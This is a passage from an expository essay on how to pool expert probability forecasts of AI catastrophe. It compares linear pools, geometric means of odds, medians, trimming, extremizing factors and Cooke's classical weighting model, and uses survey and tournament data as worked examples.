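If two experts answer 10% and 50%, copying one at random has an expected logarithmic penalty of 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. Reporting 25%, the geometric mean of their odds, lowers both penalties by about 0.11. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalties are 0.53 and 0.13, and reporting 30%, the average of their probabilities, lowers both by 0.04.

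Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic rule but nearly the same under the quadratic rule. Anyone who cares about this difference when scoring forecasts has some reason to care about it when pooling them.

This guarantee is limited because it compares the pool with a random expert, not with the truth. It also gives no extra weight to the outcome in which the catastrophe happens. For A and B, reporting 1.04% beats the random expert's logarithmic score by 0.043 whether or not the catastrophe happens. Reporting 5.05% beats it by only 0.001 if the catastrophe doesn't happen, but by 1.62 if it does. As a result, 5.05% has the better expected logarithmic score whenever the true probability is above about 2.6%. The max-min argument favours 1.04%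 only for an analyst who wants the largest guaranteed improvement over the panel.

### Splitting the outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the scaled geometric mean depends on how they are grouped, as with heavy and light rain, and the direction of the effect is predictable. Suppose one expert divides an event into parts with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and another gives the parts *b*₁ and *b*₂. Then

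√((*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂)) ≥ √(*a*₁*b*₁) + √(*a*₂*b*₂)

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only when both experts divide the event in the same proportions. Splitting an event on whose parts the experts disagree therefore lowers its share of the pool.

One of the two experts gave an epidemic 10% and a grid collapse 0.1%, and the other gave the reverse, so both put the chance of one or the other at 10.1%. Pooling their estimates over three outcomes (epidemic, grid collapse, neither) gives each catastrophe 1.09%, which lowers the total to 2.2%. Splitting the safe outcome raises the pooled chance of a catastrophe. That is why the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic rose from 1.04% to 1.08% when the analyst separated failed attempts from no attempt. Mennen's event A rose from 32.5% to 33.3% for the same reason, once someone asked about B and C.

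Because the geometric mean lacks eventwise independence, an organizer can sway the result by choosing which outcomes to list. To get a reassuringly low total, the organizer could list ten kinds of AI catastrophe on which the experts disagree and pool over that list. Fixing the outcomes in advance as "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" prevents this, but separate estimates for each kind of catastrophe will then not add up to the total.

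Partition dependence is not always a fault. Dietrich and List question eventwise independence for composite events such as "snow or wind", where the experts' opinions about each part seem relevant to the whole. "AI catastrophe" is also a composite event. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which considering the parts changes the pooled estimate. One expert gives three outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. If both are calibrated, each has nearly ruled out one outcome, which leaves the third. Pooling over all three outcomes gives the third 94.6%. An analyst who asked only about the third outcome would have received 49.98% from both experts and reported that figure.

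The same reasoning applies to the epidemic and the grid. A total of 2.2% is sensible if each expert has good grounds for dismissing the catastrophe the other fears, but 10.1% is much closer to the right total if each has merely studied one danger and neglected the other. An analyst can't tell from the pooled figure which is true, and so should ask the experts for their reasons when this pattern appears.

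### How far apart the two averages are

For small probabilities, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the gap between the two rules is close to the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of the answers. This gap depends almost entirely on how spread out the answers are. Suppose the answers are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of *s* decades. A decade is a factor of ten, or 2.3026 on the natural logarithm scale, so the standard deviation on that scale is σ = 2.3026*s*. An answer whose logarithm is *z* standard deviations above the mean logarithm is *e*^(σ*z*) times the geometric mean.

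To find the arithmetic mean, average *e*^(σ*z*) over the bell curve, whose height is proportional to *e*^(−*z*²/2). Multiplying the two adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

σ*z* − *z*²/2 = σ²/2 − (*z* − σ)²/2

The second term on the right describes another bell curve of the same shape, centred on σ, so it averages out to one. What remains is the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean:

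exp(σ²/2) = exp((2.3026*s*)²/2)

The exponent contains the square of the spread, so doubling the spread quadruples the gap when both are measured in orders of magnitude. The table compares this ratio with the ratio for a panel of ten experts whose answers fall at every tenth percentile of the same curve, from the 5th to the 95th.

| Standard deviation | Ratio from the formula | Ratio for ten experts |
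|---|---|---|
| 0.5 decades | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 decade | 14 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 decades | 390 | 35 |
| 2 decades | 40,000 | 210 |

The formula works well even for a tiny panel if the estimates are only modestly spread. Four estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war, 0.39%, 0.40%, 1.40% and 2.21%, have a standard deviation of a third of an order of magnitude. For that spread, the formula gives a ratio of 1.34 between the linear pool and the geometric mean of the odds. The actual values are 1.10% and 0.84%, a ratio of 1.31.

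When the spread is wide, small panels produce a much lower ratio than the formula gives because they lack the extreme answers that dominate the arithmetic mean. The shifted bell curve in the derivation implies that half of the arithmetic mean comes from answers more than σ standard deviations above the middle. About one expert in 94 gives an answer that high when *s* is one decade, and about one in 480,000 when *s* is two decades. A and B each lie one decade from their midpoint, so the formula gives a ratio of 14, but the actual ratio of 5.05% to 1.04% is under five.

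The ceiling at 100% lowers the ratio further. If the geometric mean is 0.1%, the arithmetic mean can be at most a thousand times as large, so no panel can have a ratio of 40,000. Even a ratio of 210 is impossible in that case, since the highest of the ten experts would have to answer 195%. Capping that answer at 99% lowers the arithmetic mean from 21% to about 11%, which is still more than a hundred times the 0.1% in the middle of the panel.

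## Medians, trimming and very small answers

Very small answers have little effect on a linear pool, but they can lower the geometric mean of odds a lot, because log-odds fall steeply as a probability approaches zero.

A small change *d* in an expert's probability *p* changes that expert's log-odds by about *d*/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the expert has weight *w*, a linear pool moves by *wd*. The pooled probability *F* from a log-odds average moves by about

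*wd* × *F*(1 − *F*)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

For small probabilities, the extra factor is close to *F*/*p*, the pooled figure divided by the individual answer. An answer a hundred times lower than the pooled figure therefore has about a hundred times as much influence, per percentage point, as it would have in a linear pool, and an answer ten times higher has about a tenth as much.

### One zero in a panel of five

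Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and zero. The linear pool is 3.22%. The last expert's odds are zero, so the product of all five odds is zero, and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of zero whatever the other four say, unless one of them says 100%. In that case the formula is undefined, because it multiplies zero by infinity.

The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small positive number. With 0.1% the geometric mean of odds gives 0.89%, with 0.01% it gives 0.56%, and with 1 in a million it gives 0.23%. The linear pool stays between 3.22% and 3.24% for all three substitutes. In a panel of five, making the substitute ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of ten, about 1.58. The choice of substitute therefore changes the geometric result by about a factor of four, although the expert didn't specify which one to use.

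In a panel of a hundred, one zero matters much less, since making the value substituted for it ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by only 1.02. But larger panels usually contain more zeros. If 5% of the members answer zero, the same change divides the pooled odds by 1.12, however large the panel is.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 163 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven answered zero, and the lowest positive answer was about 1 in 100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests.

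Converted to a constant annual risk, the positive answers have a geometric mean of 0.0055%. Counting each answer of zero as 1 in a million for the whole period lowers this to about 0.0038%, and counting it as 1 in 100 billion lowers it to about 0.0023%. The arithmetic mean falls from 0.120% to 0.115% in both cases.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Giving small answers so much influence makes sense only if people can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance. An experiment with members of the public suggests that many cannot.

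For comparison with the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different response format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to give the chance of extinction by 2100 as "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, for extinction caused by AI.

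The new form changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show which mattered more. The examples probably had some effect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only want to convey that the risk is very low. If they only wanted to convey that, averaging log-odds would wrongly treat their answers as measurements.

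The "1 in x" format could also have confused some respondents. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using it to compare risks, because readers may think a larger denominator means a larger risk. A respondent who made that mistake and thought extinction was more likely than death by lightning would have written a number above 300,000.

None of this makes the original 5% more trustworthy. Asking for percentages may push answers up, since people rarely use them for anything below 1%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. The tournament's participants also had anchors in their background material on AI, which listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%.

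The institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. The form may well affect them less, because many had settled views or practice with probabilities. But even a shift one third as large on a logarithmic scale would change their answers by a factor of about 90.

If only some of a panel's answers shift in this way, the effect on the combined estimate depends on the pooling rule. Suppose five experts all answer 5%, but one of them would have answered 1 in 15 million on the other form. Giving that expert the other form lowers the linear pool from 5% to 4% and the geometric mean of odds from 5% to 0.35%. The median stays at 5%.

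The median gives no protection if the form shifts everyone's answer, and the 5% and the 1 in 15 million were both medians. A linear pool might have changed less, because a few people who still answered 10% would have kept the mean up. If one respondent in a hundred did so, the mean would be at least 0.1%.

Better measurement would help more than any change of pooling rule. The institute lists better ways of obtaining low-probability forecasts among its research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Researchers can test these methods on events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger reports early signs, from a few hundred people, that some methods are more accurate than others.

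### Clipping, winsorizing and trimming

Until then, analysts have to decide how to handle the small answers they already have. Each of the usual methods discards some information, and they give quite different combined estimates for the panel of five.

| Treatment of the five answers | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.2% | 0% |
| Drop the zero | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Clip at 0.01% | 3.2% | 0.56% |
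| Winsorize one answer at each end | 2.2% | 0.77% |
| Trim one answer at each end | 2.0% | 0.80% |
| Take the median | 1% | 1% |

Dropping the zero gives the highest figure in both columns. It is equivalent to assuming that the omitted expert agrees with the pooled estimate of the other four, which is a strange way to treat someone who called the event impossible. Some advocates of the geometric mean defend dropping zeros on the grounds that anyone who answers zero is not taking the question seriously. In the tournament, however, six of the seven zeros on AI extinction came from superforecasters, so dropping them mainly removes answers from the more sceptical of the two groups.

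Clipping raises every answer below a chosen floor to the floor, and usually lowers answers near 100% in the same way. It keeps the sceptic on the panel but discards all differences below the floor. A particular floor is sometimes justified. For example, if the form accepted only whole percentages, a zero may mean "less than 0.5%". A floor of 0.01% or 1 in a million, chosen for convenience, has no such justification, and an analyst who chooses it after seeing the answers partly determines the combined estimate.

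Winsorizing bases the floor on the panel's own answers. It replaces the most extreme answers with the nearest ones that remain, so the panel of five becomes 5%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.1%. A common version moves everything outside the 5th and 95th percentiles to those limits, which removes zeros only if they make up less than 5% of the answers. In the tournament, 4.3% of the answers on AI extinction were zeros, so the 5th percentile was positive. On extinction from nuclear war, ten of 161 answers (6.2%) were zeros, so the 5th percentile was zero and winsorizing would have left the geometric mean of odds at zero.

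Trimming both ends of a lopsided set of estimates shifts the linear pool away from the longer tail. In the panel with nine answers of 0.001% and one of 50%, trimming one answer at each end lowers the linear pool from 5% to 0.001%. That is an improvement if the 50% was entered by mistake, but if the tenth expert was right, the trimmed pool leaves out nearly all of the expected harm.

Trimming also drops answers for being the highest or lowest, which is a poor guide to their quality. Some of the tournament's participants recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is contradictory. An analyst can exclude such answers for that reason, wherever they fall in the range.

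### When the median matches the log-odds average

The median is the extreme case of trimming, since it uses only the order of the answers and the value of the middle one. Advocates of the geometric mean of odds recommend the median when the data contain badly calibrated outliers that the analyst cannot identify and remove, as is the case for most panels on AI catastrophes.

Converting probabilities to log-odds preserves their order, so with an odd number of experts, the median of the log-odds converts back to exactly the median of the probabilities. If the log-odds are spread symmetrically, their median equals their average, so the median gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds. In that case, the median is a more robust way to calculate the log-odds average, because no single answer can move it far.

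Among the tournament's nonzero answers on AI extinction, the median annual risk was 0.0129%. The 95th percentile was 46 times higher, but the 5th percentile was more than 10,000 times lower. The very small answers pulled the geometric mean down to 0.0055%, less than half the median. The experiment with the two forms is a reason to doubt that these answers reflect real knowledge, but an analyst who thinks they do should prefer the geometric mean.

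A split panel causes the median a different kind of trouble. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and after 50 to 100 hours of work per person the two groups had hardly converged. Imagine a panel of eleven drawn from such camps, with six sceptics and five concerned members. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned member has these effects:

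| Pooling rule | Six sceptics, five concerned | Five sceptics, six concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 25% |
| Linear pool | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 2.3% |

When the answers split evenly between 0.1% and 25%, the median is the midpoint of the two, and the analyst has to choose which scale to compute it on. Averaging the probabilities gives 12.6%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.8%. So the median avoids the choice between the two averages only when there are answers near the middle.

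Medians of separate outcomes also need not add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects of machines that match human abilities, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median answers were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, a total of 75%, while the means were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, a total of 100%.

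### Means and medians in published surveys

Most headline figures for AI catastrophe are medians. The means, where they are available, are higher.

| Respondents | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| XPT participants, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, annual risk to 2100 | 156, without zeros | 0.013% | 0.12% |
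| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |

The summit's respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, so their answers are weak evidence of how concerned AI researchers are in general. The gap between their mean and median is small because an answer of 100% is only four times their median. In the tournament, where the median comes to 1% for the period to 2100, an answer of 100% would be about a hundred times the median, so the highest answers can raise the mean much further above it. The tournament's mean annual risk is nine times its median. The ratio for the whole period would be somewhat lower, because high annual risks cannot compound to more than 100%.

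As in the survey of AI researchers, the lower half of the tournament's positive answers contributed little to the mean, at most about 5% of it. The median would be the same if everyone above it had answered 100%.

In the 2023 survey, a fairly small change of opinion could have doubled the median from 5% to 10%, because respondents were almost evenly divided around 10%. IFLScience quotes the study as reporting that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance.

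The same article calls the 5% the "mean prediction", although it was the median. Specialists use the words loosely too. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes the experts' 6% for extinction from any cause as "averaged across all of the experts", but it was their median. A reader who multiplies such a median by the size of the loss to estimate the expected harm will usually get too low an answer.

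Newer surveys do not yet fill the gap. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 edition of the survey of AI researchers, but the results were not yet available when the organisation wrote the page. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs panels that question the same experts repeatedly, and has studied the biological and cyber risks of AI. Its chief executive says that experts and superforecasters have so far been relatively aligned on those two risks. The pooling rule would still matter even if the groups agreed, because two groups with the same median can each contain answers that differ by several orders of magnitude.

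Some forecasters recommend publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles along with the number of answers. These figures show the spread, but readers can't calculate the mean from them, and the mean can depend heavily on answers above the 90th percentile. In the tournament, the single highest answer on AI extinction accounted for about 17% of the mean annual risk. Readers need the individual answers to compare pooling rules.

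## Extremizing the pooled estimate

The averages, medians and trimmed means all fall between the panel's lowest and highest answers. Sometimes the right figure lies outside that range. In Mennen's example, both experts answered 25%, but their combined evidence justified 50%. Extremizing tries to correct for this by moving the pooled figure further from the probability the experts started with.

### One clue or two

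Suppose two experts both start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. Each then finds a clue that is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as otherwise. Their odds rise to 5 to 99, so both estimate 4.8%. If they found two independent clues, an analyst who knew about both would multiply the original odds by five twice, which gives 25 to 99, or 20%. If they found the same clue, the combined estimate should stay at 4.8%.

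The analyst receives two answers of 4.8% whether they rest on one shared clue or two separate ones. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all return 4.8%, which is correct if the clue is shared but less than a quarter of the correct figure if the clues are separate.

Clues can also be reassuring. If each clue were five times less likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, both experts would answer 0.2%, and two separate clues would together justify 0.04%. If one expert found a worrying clue and the other an equally strong reassuring one, the two would cancel and the right answer would be 1%, which the geometric mean of odds already gives.

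In each case, the correction moves the pooled figure away from the 1% where both experts began. The general formula is

pooled log-odds = *b* + *d* × (mean log-odds − *b*)

where *b* is the log-odds of the starting point and *d* is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 pulls the pool back towards the starting point.

If *n* experts each hold independent evidence, the right factor is *n*, because their movements add up to *n* times the average. If they all hold the same evidence, it is 1. Most panels fall somewhere between. Suppose ten experts share nine clues and each has one private clue, with all the clues equally strong and pointing the same way. Each expert has ten clues and the panel has nineteen, so the right factor is 1.9. A hundred such experts would have 109 clues, and the factor would be 10.9. But if half the private clues pointed the other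 way, they would cancel and the factor would be 1. The right factor can therefore differ from question to question, even for the same panel.

### Fitting the factor to past forecasts

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of human forecasts tend to be too cautious. This is partly because of random error near the ends of the scale. Someone whose evidence supports 99% might carelessly report 80% but can't report more than 100%, so errors pull the average of the probabilities towards the middle. Such errors don't have this effect on the median or, arguably, on the average of the log-odds.

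The rest of the cause is that forecasters know they lack information others may have, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than their own evidence would suggest. Each may be well calibrated, but if they all say 60% based on different information, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. This caution affects the median and both averages.

Baron and colleagues searched for the extremizing factor that minimized squared error on 80 questions about international events, with 50% as the starting point. For forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best factor was 2.43 for the mean probability and 1.78 for the median. For the others, it was 3.08 and 2.34. The self-rated experts needed less correction, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. The median factors are probably the better guide for an analyst who averages log-odds,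 since the mean factors also correct for errors at the ends of the scale.

In some later data, the best factor was below 1, probably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. Very small estimates of AI catastrophe could also be too extreme, since the response form can shift them so far. With a starting point of 50%, a factor of 0.5 turns a pooled 1% into 9%.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a formula with one adjustable parameter and applies it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. According to one summary of the results, the best factor by which to multiply the averaged log-odds was between 1.16 and 3.92. The lower factor changes a pooled estimate of 30% to 27% and one of 1% to 0.48%, while the higher factor changes them to 3.5% and about 1 in 67 million.

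As with Ranjan and Gneiting's correction, an analyst of AI catastrophes would have to borrow the extremizing factor from other kinds of questions. A factor from geopolitics would reflect how much the geopolitical forecasters' knowledge overlapped and how cautious they were, and AI experts may differ in both respects.

### A factor for the worst case

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive an extremizing factor without using past forecasts. They imagine an adversary who knows the analyst's method and distributes information among the experts to make that method perform as badly as possible. The analyst knows the experts' answers and the prior, which is the estimate anyone would give before seeing evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden measure performance as the reduction in squared error compared with reporting the prior, divided by the reduction that someone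 with all the experts' evidence could achieve.

Their result assumes that every expert starts from the same prior and updates correctly, and that evidence has a form of diminishing returns, which they call projective substitutes. Roughly, a new piece of evidence must be worth less to people who already have more. Without a condition like this, pooling can fail completely. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, two experts each see a different one, and the question is whether the coins match. Each expert can only estimate 50%, so no formula can recover the answer from their estimates, even though what they saw would settle it if combined.

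Under these assumptions, the recommended factor for *n* experts is

*d* = *n*(√(3*n*² − 3*n* + 1) − 2)/(*n*² − *n* − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, for large panels. With five experts, extremizing by this factor guarantees at least 41% of the possible improvement, compared with 34% for the plain average and 20% for an expert picked at random.

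The factor stays low because too much extremizing can do far more damage than too little. Neyman and Roughgarden compare a panel whose members all hold independent evidence with one whose members all hold the same evidence. For ten experts, their formulas give these shares of the possible improvement:

| Factor | Ten independent pieces of evidence | One piece that all ten share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
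| 1.5 | 28% | 75% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | −300% |
| 10 | 100% | −8,000% |

If the forecasters all have the same evidence, an extremizing factor above 2 gives a worse estimate than the prior alone. The fitted factors of 2.43 and 3.08 did well because the forecasters in that study evidently had different evidence or were more cautious than the theory assumes.

### From averages to log-odds

The theorem concerns averages of real-valued estimates under squared error. This includes averages of probabilities, since a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is one if the event happens and zero otherwise. Some advocates of the geometric mean of odds apply the same factor to log-odds instead, and acknowledge that they are stretching the result. One difficulty is that the theorem assumes each expert's answer equals the conclusion they would expect to reach, on average, after seeing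 everyone's evidence. This is true of a well-calibrated expert's probability, but not generally of their log-odds. One of the two people who proved the theorem has said that the factor should ultimately come from data.

The two versions give very different results for rare events. Suppose every member of a large panel answers 1%, and the starting point is 1 in 10,000. Extremizing the average probability by a factor of 1.73 gives 1.7%, while extremizing the average log-odds by the same factor gives about 23%.

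The theorem supports the lower figure only if the evidence has diminishing returns, and evidence about rare events often doesn't. Two independent clues that would each raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1% would together raise it to about 50%. If both clues always appear before a catastrophe, learning the second reduces the expected squared error about fifty times as much as learning the first. Log-odds are better suited to such clues because independent evidence adds up on that scale. But if the panelists all share the same evidence, the right answer is still 1%.

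### The starting point

Baron and colleagues push estimates away from 50%, which suits questions with two roughly comparable outcomes, such as which of two parties will win an election. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) conclude from theory that a weighted average should instead move away from the "marginal mean". For a yes-or-no event, this is the base rate, or the probability before anyone has seen evidence about the particular case.

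For everyday forecasting questions, the choice of starting point has a moderate effect. In one large set of geopolitical questions, about 20% of the events happened. With a factor of 1.73, a pooled 10% becomes 2.2% if the analyst starts at 50%, and 5.8% if the analyst starts at 20%. For AI catastrophes, the plausible starting points span several orders of magnitude. The table shows how they change the result for a pooled estimate of 1%.

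| Starting point | Factor of 1.73 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.035% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 0.028% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 23% | 91% |

Dividing the starting point by ten multiplies the extremized odds by about 5.4 when the extremizing factor is 1.73, and by about 32 when it is 2.5. Extremizing lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe if the starting point is above the pooled figure and raises it if the starting point is below.

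Starting at 50% treats an answer of 1% as strong reassurance, as though the experts would have thought a catastrophe as likely as not before they looked into it. Few people would defend that starting point for an epidemic that someone causes with an AI system's help. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 also needs to be justified, and there is no obvious class of past events from which to calculate one. Comparing advanced AI with earlier technologies will give a very low rate, while comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species may give a high one. Much of the experts' disagreement about the risk is disagreement about the base rate.

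Forecasters have suggested ways around this. One is to start from an earlier pooled answer to the same question, so that extremizing amplifies any change since then, though this works only if the earlier answer was sound. Another is to ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, tell them not to research it much, and use their pooled answer as the starting point for extremizing the experts' answer.

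The closest available comparison uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's medians for AI extinction. If the analyst extremizes away from the superforecasters' 0.38%, a factor of 1.73 raises the experts' 3% to about 12%. If the analyst extremizes away from 50% instead, the same factor lowers the 3% to 0.24%. But the superforecasters had also studied the question, so their median is a poor stand-in for what people would say before seeing the evidence.

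Even with a cautious factor, the result depends heavily on the starting point. The worst-case factor for two experts is only 1.29. Applied to Experts A and B's log-odds average of 1.04%, it gives 0.28% from a starting point of 50% and 3.9% from a starting point of 1 in 10,000. These results differ by a factor of 14, nearly three times the factor between the linear pool and the log-odds average.

### Wide disagreement

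The formula uses only the average of the answers, not how far apart they are. One of the researchers behind the worst-case result strongly suspects that a better rule would extremize less when the answers are close together, since closeness suggests that the experts know the same things. By that reasoning, wide disagreement calls for more extremizing. Baron and colleagues similarly see no clear reason to extremize less when judgments vary more but have the same average.

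This reasoning assumes that experts disagree because they have different evidence. With AI catastrophes, they may disagree because they started from different opinions. Suppose expert A began at 0.01% and expert B at 1.1%, and the same evidence then multiplied both experts' odds by ten. They would now answer 0.1% and 10%, a hundredfold difference, yet neither has evidence that the other lacks, so there is no reason to extremize. The formula also needs a single starting point, which these two experts never shared. For panels like this, wide disagreement is a reason to keep the extremizing factor close to 1.

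*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) uses the skewness of the forecasts as well as their average. If a few forecasters know something decisive that the majority don't, their answers will form a tail on one side. Skewness measures this asymmetry as the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when the longer tail is on the high side.

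Answers near zero have a long upper tail even without a dissenting group, because none of them can fall below zero. Powell and colleagues therefore subtract the skewness of a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between zero and one, with the same mean and variance. The pooled log-odds are then

*a* + *s* × (log-odds of the mean probability) + *c* × (cube root of the excess skewness)

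The values of *a*, *s* and *c* are estimated from past questions. On 462 geopolitical questions, with an average of about 500 forecasters each, *c* was positive, so dissenting minorities tended to be well informed. Including the skewness raised *s*, the extremizing factor, from 3.4 to 4.8. An analyst can extremize the average more when a separate term accounts for an informed minority that disagrees.

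This adjustment can reduce the influence of the few people on an AI panel who give high probabilities. In the panel with nine answers of 0.001% and one of 50%, the skewness is about 2.7, while a beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a skewness of about 3.9. The excess is therefore negative, and with a positive *c* the extra term lowers the pooled estimate, as if the dissenting minority were the sceptics. The method was not designed for panels of ten with nearly all the answers close to zero, and applying its geopolitical coefficients to such a panel would give a misleading result.

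### Experts who read the same arguments

How much to extremize therefore depends on how much each expert knows that the others don't. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes is public, including benchmark results, published incidents and a fairly small number of well-known arguments. If fifty people are worried because they have all read the same argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had a separate reason to worry.

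*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes, however, that forecasters who study the same articles about an election may rely on different parts of them. Similarly, a virologist and a security engineer can read the same report on AI misuse and each notice a problem the other misses. Some experts also have private evidence, for example from testing unreleased models or from laboratory work with pathogens. The case for extremizing is stronger for a panel with varied backgrounds than for one whose members all rely on the same published arguments.

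Discussion between rounds, as in the IDEA protocol, weakens the case for extremizing. If the virologist has explained a clue and the engineer has taken it into account, both answers already reflect it, and extremizing would count it again. An analyst might reasonably extremize the private first-round answers but not the final ones.

Asking each expert one more question can help show what information the experts share. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a method for one-off forecasts by judges with no track record, in which each judge gives an estimate and predicts the average estimate of the other judges. An expert who answers 5% but expects the others to average 0.5% probably thinks the others are missing something, while one who expects them to average 5% as well is more likely to be relying on common knowledge. These predictions may be harder to interpret for AI risk, because experts can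 look up their colleagues' answers in published surveys. An expert may therefore expect disagreement without having any evidence that the others lack.

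## Weighting experts by tested performance

Testing experts on questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't gives more direct evidence of what they know than asking them to predict one another's answers. The analyst can then give more weight to those who do best. The best-developed method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for subjects such as volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and foodborne disease. Its name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the known answers support it.

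### Two scores and a weight

For each test question, the expert gives a median, a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These figures, called quantiles, divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions.

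Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the fractions of the *N* true answers that fell into each interval. The mismatch between these fractions and the expert's probabilities is

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

where an empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. With enough questions, it comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that the expert's hits and misses would be an extraordinary coincidence if the stated probabilities were right.

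An expert could score well on calibration just by giving very wide ranges. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that contains every expert's figures and the true answer, with some margin. If the four intervals take up shares *r*₁ to *r*₄ of a uniform background range, the information score for that question is

0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

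The analyst averages this over all the questions. The expert's weight before rescaling is then

*w* = calibration × information, if calibration is at least *α*

*w* = 0, if calibration is below *α*

The rescaled weights go into a linear pool of the experts' distributions.

Cooke treats an expert's weight as a reward and uses the cutoff *α* to ensure that experts can maximize their expected long-run reward only by reporting what they believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cutoff should be, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information on the test questions. This search often removes experts with good scores as well as those with bad scores.

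A common variant uses each question's information score instead of the average, so experts can reduce their own influence on a subject they know less about by giving a wider range. This is a drawback for AI catastrophes because, if the analyst asks for a range around an annual rate of catastrophe, an expert who admits to being very uncertain loses weight to an equally well-calibrated colleague who claims to know the rate closely.

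### Three experts and ten questions

Suppose ten test questions ask for percentages, and the true answers are 20, 35, 42, 47, 49, 51, 53, 58, 65 and 80. Three invented experts, C, D and E, give a median of 50 for every question and differ only in how wide their ranges are. The background range is 0 to 100 for every question.

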